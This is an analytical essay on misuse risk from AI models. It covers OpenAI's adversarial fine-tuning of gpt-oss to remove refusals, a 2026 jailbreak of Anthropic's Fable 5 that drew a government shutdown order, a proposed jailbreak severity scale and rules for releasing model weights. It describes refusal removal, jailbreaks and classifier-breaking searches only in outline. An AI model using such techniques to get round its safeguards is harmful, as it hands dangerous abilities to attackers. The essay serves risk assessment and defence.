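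The team trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles to improve its skill, but its score on harder puzzles written for professionals rose by less than the margin of error. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Removing refusals could not help because the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general faults such as poor time management and giving up too soon.

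The team estimated that 367 tries at each professional puzzle would raise the success rate to 75%. That many tries may be practical for an attacker searching public code for flaws on a private machine, but would probably deter one trying to stay hidden on a live system.

The study also found little benefit from a mild form of data filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology-related collections in gpt-oss's training data by about half. OpenAI's o4-mini had similar general ability and no such cut, yet it did no better than gpt-oss in biology after the same training to remove refusals. *Deep Ignorance* found a much larger effect, but its strictest filter removed every document that the word search flagged.

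### Why OpenAI published the weights

OpenAI's safety policy rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had rated o3 below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall, which suggested that even a well-funded attacker could not raise gpt-oss to High.

The company also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored about as well as gpt-oss without web search. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities available to attackers but would not significantly advance the frontier. They say these findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

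The comparison with other open-weight models was a strict test of gpt-oss, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K2 might have improved just as much under the same attack. The comparison with o3 was more lenient, because it used scores from a version of o3 without refusals. Attackers could reach o3 only through OpenAI's servers, and would have had to defeat all its safeguards to get the same results. Those scores are therefore a reasonable benchmark for how dangerous gpt-oss was, but a poor measure of the capabilities attackers already had.

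The fine-tuned gpt-oss may also have been only slightly below the High threshold. It performed about as well as o3 in SecureBio's tests, and in July 2025 OpenAI had already begun treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

The researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated what the model can do. Their training data was limited, they gave the model only basic tools, and they did not train it on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Some scores were uncertain by several percentage points. More fundamentally, the test covered the attacks OpenAI could mount in 2025, but attackers can keep improving their methods for as long as copies of the model exist.

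### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its vetted partners. On 12 June, a US government order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic said the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

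The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. Its safeguards were supposed to block this task in some circumstances. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave other models the same problems. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had elicited routine defensive work and none of the hacking abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

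This is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because a jailbreak that produced a few ordinary results might produce more serious ones when used by someone else. Anthropic's announcement also gives no figures for how many attempts or how much guidance the weaker models needed.

The government had some reason to worry. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, too risky to release publicly. An easy way past Fable 5's safeguards could therefore have been dangerous.

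Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained the classifier that blocks the technique. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

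It isn't clear how much each step contributed to the government's decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which Lutnick reportedly said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity. The restrictions may have ended partly because of these promises.

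The episode also affected OpenAI, which in late June limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners before a wider release. OpenAI did this at the government's request but said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and had no common scale for judging it. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group set up by leading AI developers, proposed one. It grades a jailbreak by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

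These closely match three of the four criteria in the draft that Anthropic had published in July, after starting work on it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The sum of the scores on the draft's four criteria determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically level 0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it.

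The criteria cover some of the inputs in the ranking and leave out others:

| Criterion in Anthropic's draft | Closest part of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | What the attacker gets, compared with existing tools |
| Breadth of capability gain | The number of tasks over which the attacker can spread the discovery cost |
| Ease of weaponization | Reuse cost: the skill, time and attempts needed by someone who knows the technique |
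| Discoverability | The skill and time needed to find or obtain the technique |

The draft usefully separates two kinds of attacker skill. Ease of weaponization depends on how much the attacker must know about manipulating AI models, while capability gain depends partly on how much they must know about hacking. Capability gain is lower if only an expert can tell the jailbroken model's good answers from its bad ones.

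No criterion directly measures access, money, data or compute. Two otherwise identical jailbreaks would get the same score even if one worked in a public chat window and the other needed control of the system prompt. This omission matters for tools like the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, which would be easy to obtain once published but would still require an ordinary attacker to have enough accounts to send hundreds of thousands of queries.

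The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software, which was publicly disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw would have been serious at the time if no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would be level 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report, that jailbreak would also be level 0. Anthropic wrote the draft soon after making this argument to defend itself, so the score would not independently support the argument. But comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible, since blocking an answer protects nobody if the attacker can easily get it elsewhere.

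A shared scale also needs someone impartial to apply it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks, decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI has had this experience even though it tests models for many of the companies and has personal contacts at others, which probably gives it more influence than a lone researcher has.

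### A rule for release

The same criteria can help with a release decision. Once a stripped version of an open-weight model is online, the technique is easy to obtain, takes little effort to use and works on many tasks, and the developer cannot fix it. The developer then only has to judge the capability gain. With a closed model, the developer also has to consider how much effort the technique takes.

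This suggests a rule: judge a model by the cheapest attack its planned access allows, and by what that attack adds to what is already available. "Cheapest" depends on the attacker, because someone with hardware and someone with an approved account can afford different attacks. For an attacker with resources *b*, covering all five inputs,

added ability(*b*) = max(0, *N*(*b*) − *E*(*b*))

*N*(*b*) is the highest level of dangerous ability this attacker can get from the new model through any attack the model's planned access allows. *E*(*b*) is the highest level they can get from existing models and tools. The formula includes only the attacks each attacker has the resources to carry out, so it does not require a complete ranking of attacks.

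Suppose that dangerous ability runs from 0 to 100. A stripped open-weight model with a score of 50 is already free to download, and a new model would score 70 without its safeguards. Breaking the new model through an API takes $1,400 of expert work, while removing refusals from its weights takes $5. Leaving aside the hardware to run the models, the choice of access has these effects:

| Attacker's budget | Already available | Added by an API release | Added by publishing the weights |
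|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| $5,000 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with $5 can get the extra 20 points. If it offers only an API, attackers must be able to afford the jailbreak, and the vendor may then block it. A developer who considered only an attacker with $5,000 would see no difference between the two releases.

OpenAI planned to release the weights of gpt-oss, so the least demanding attack would require few resources. The attack would add little to what was already possible in August 2025. In hacking, OpenAI found no significant addition. In biology, the fine-tuned model beat DeepSeek-R1 by a few points on SecureBio's tests and was clearly better than other open-weight models at solving laboratory problems. The rule therefore supports the release, though the case for biology is weaker than the comparison with o3 suggests. The evidence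 would have been stronger if OpenAI had also fine-tuned the rival models.

Anthropic planned to offer Fable 5 through chat and an API. If its comparison with other models is right, the jailbreak in Amazon's report added nothing to what attackers could already do with those models, so it did not justify keeping Fable 5 off the market. The government could not have known this on 12 June without testing other models. A short suspension while it checked would have been easier to defend than an order based on nationality, which left American attackers free to use the model until Anthropic shut it off for everyone.

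The rule also requires looking for other attacks that Fable 5's access allows. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak when it restored the model, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported in July that the safeguards had held in FAR.AI's tests. Those results support selling access with continued monitoring, but they are provisional because the UK institute had broken Anthropic's earlier classifiers with an automated search.

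The rule allows Fable 5's release through an API but rejects publishing its weights. Anthropic described Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. If editing the published weights removed Fable 5's safeguards, as it has for open-weight models, anyone with suitable hardware could have gained those abilities for a few dollars.

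### Anthropic pauses general releases

Better models need better safeguards, because a jailbreak that takes the same effort will give the attacker more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the risk of misuse depends heavily on what safeguards developers build and how they test them. He also disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

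The pause has delayed some launches, and the quoted passage gives no end date. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has delayed its latest model by six weeks and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Anthropic also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

This decision applies the rule to a closed model. Anthropic considers its current classifiers good enough for the models it already sells, but not for more capable ones. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement, because the passage does not include a test that the improved classifiers must pass. If Anthropic published a target, such as the number of hours an expert should need to find a universal jailbreak, outsiders could tell whether the pause had achieved its purpose.

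A company can pause its own general releases more easily than it can make competitors pause theirs. Amodei says he wants Anthropic to put pressure on the rest of the industry by showing that responsible practices are possible. But if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, attackers will use that model instead.

### The case for publishing weights

The argument from added risk is strongest when a similar model is already available, because withholding another one denies attackers almost nothing while other people lose its benefits.

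Safety research is one of those benefits. Arditi and colleagues needed to examine and change models' internal activity to find the refusal direction, and the tests of tamper resistance also needed weights. Outsiders can seldom do such work on a closed model. Open weights also help competition, because a small company can build on a strong model without depending on a vendor that might raise prices or withdraw the product.

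The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) weighed these arguments in a July 2024 report. It compared the risks of open weights with those posed by closed models and existing technology. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights then, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. That was a reasonable position in 2024, but open-weight models have since become much better at tasks such as writing exploits, so the report does not settle whether to restrict new ones.

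Withholding weights may also achieve only a delay, since open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by just a few months.

### The case for restraint

The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that the developer cannot take them back. Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 on the day of the government's order because it had not published the weights. A developer can therefore release a model through an API first and learn about it before deciding whether to publish the weights.

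This irreversibility matters less if competitors soon match the model, because the model then adds less risk. But other developers may catch up partly by building on the published model, in which case its release has made the later risk arrive sooner.

Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 for dangerous ability, experts consider 75 unacceptable, and the rule lets each developer exceed the best existing model by five points. The next five releases could score 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75, so the last would reach the unacceptable level even though every developer had followed the rule.

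Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers should consider absolute risk as well as added risk. They expected even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued. The rule should therefore let a developer publish weights only if the added ability is small and the total ability, after the strongest realistic attack, stays below a fixed limit.

The limit should not rise whenever somebody publishes a more dangerous model, because then it would no longer limit anything. But if attackers can already download an equally dangerous model for free, one company's restraint will keep little from them. The limit works best when every developer capable of exceeding it accepts it.

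The comparison with existing models can also reward weak safeguards. If one vendor leaves a powerful model easy to jailbreak, its competitors can say that a jailbreak of their own model adds no risk. Each claim may be true, but attackers still gain more models to choose from and become harder to stop. Developers should therefore not count a weakness that a vendor could quickly fix the same way as a stripped model that nobody can recall.

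### What Europe and the US ask about tampering

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, covers the most capable models. It calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaks, taking into account the developer's release plans.

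That standard is hard for open-weight models to meet, since no defence in TamperBench withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. The word "sufficiently" leaves room for a developer to argue, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, that the model would be acceptable even without its refusals. The developer would then need evidence about the altered model, not just refusal rates for the original.

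The code also covers theft of weights. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template for company safety policies that it says draws mainly on the code's safety and security chapter (METR, 2025). The template's requirements include encrypting unreleased weights, limiting unmonitored access to them and guarding against insiders, but they don't apply to a model that is less capable than an open-weight model already on the market. This extends the added-risk argument to security, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available as a free download. As a result, each stronger open release can reduce the protection companies must give their own weaker models.

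US commitments focus on giving testers access. A week before Fable 5's launch, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. The order gave several national security bodies, including the NSA and CISA, shared responsibility for testing. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks, share its new safeguards for testing and provide computing power for government research.

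Anthropic's promises suit a model that stays on the company's servers. They do not include testing versions whose weights an attacker has changed, which is the test an open release needs most. They also apply only to Anthropic, whose products are already hard to jailbreak, and do not cover open-weight models from developers that have made no such promises.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September, encourages them to bring in outside evaluators. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has since given METR, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture access similar to what its employees have. Evaluators with that access could test a model before and after removing its refusals, without creating a copy the public could download.

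FAR.AI has proposed a more specific minimum for closed models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* sets out a standard that includes only defences other developers already use in their products, so a company could not easily dismiss it as impractical. However, a downloaded copy of a model would lose many of these defences.

Amodei wants legislation to go further by requiring risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and by limiting the pace of development. He has suggested letting a federal standards centre decide when a pause is warranted. He prefers pauses that last until safeguards are ready over limits on computing power, because such pauses would give companies a reason to improve their safeguards. For a model with published weights, such a law would need to take effect before release, since a later pause could stop the developer's next model but not the one already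 in circulation.
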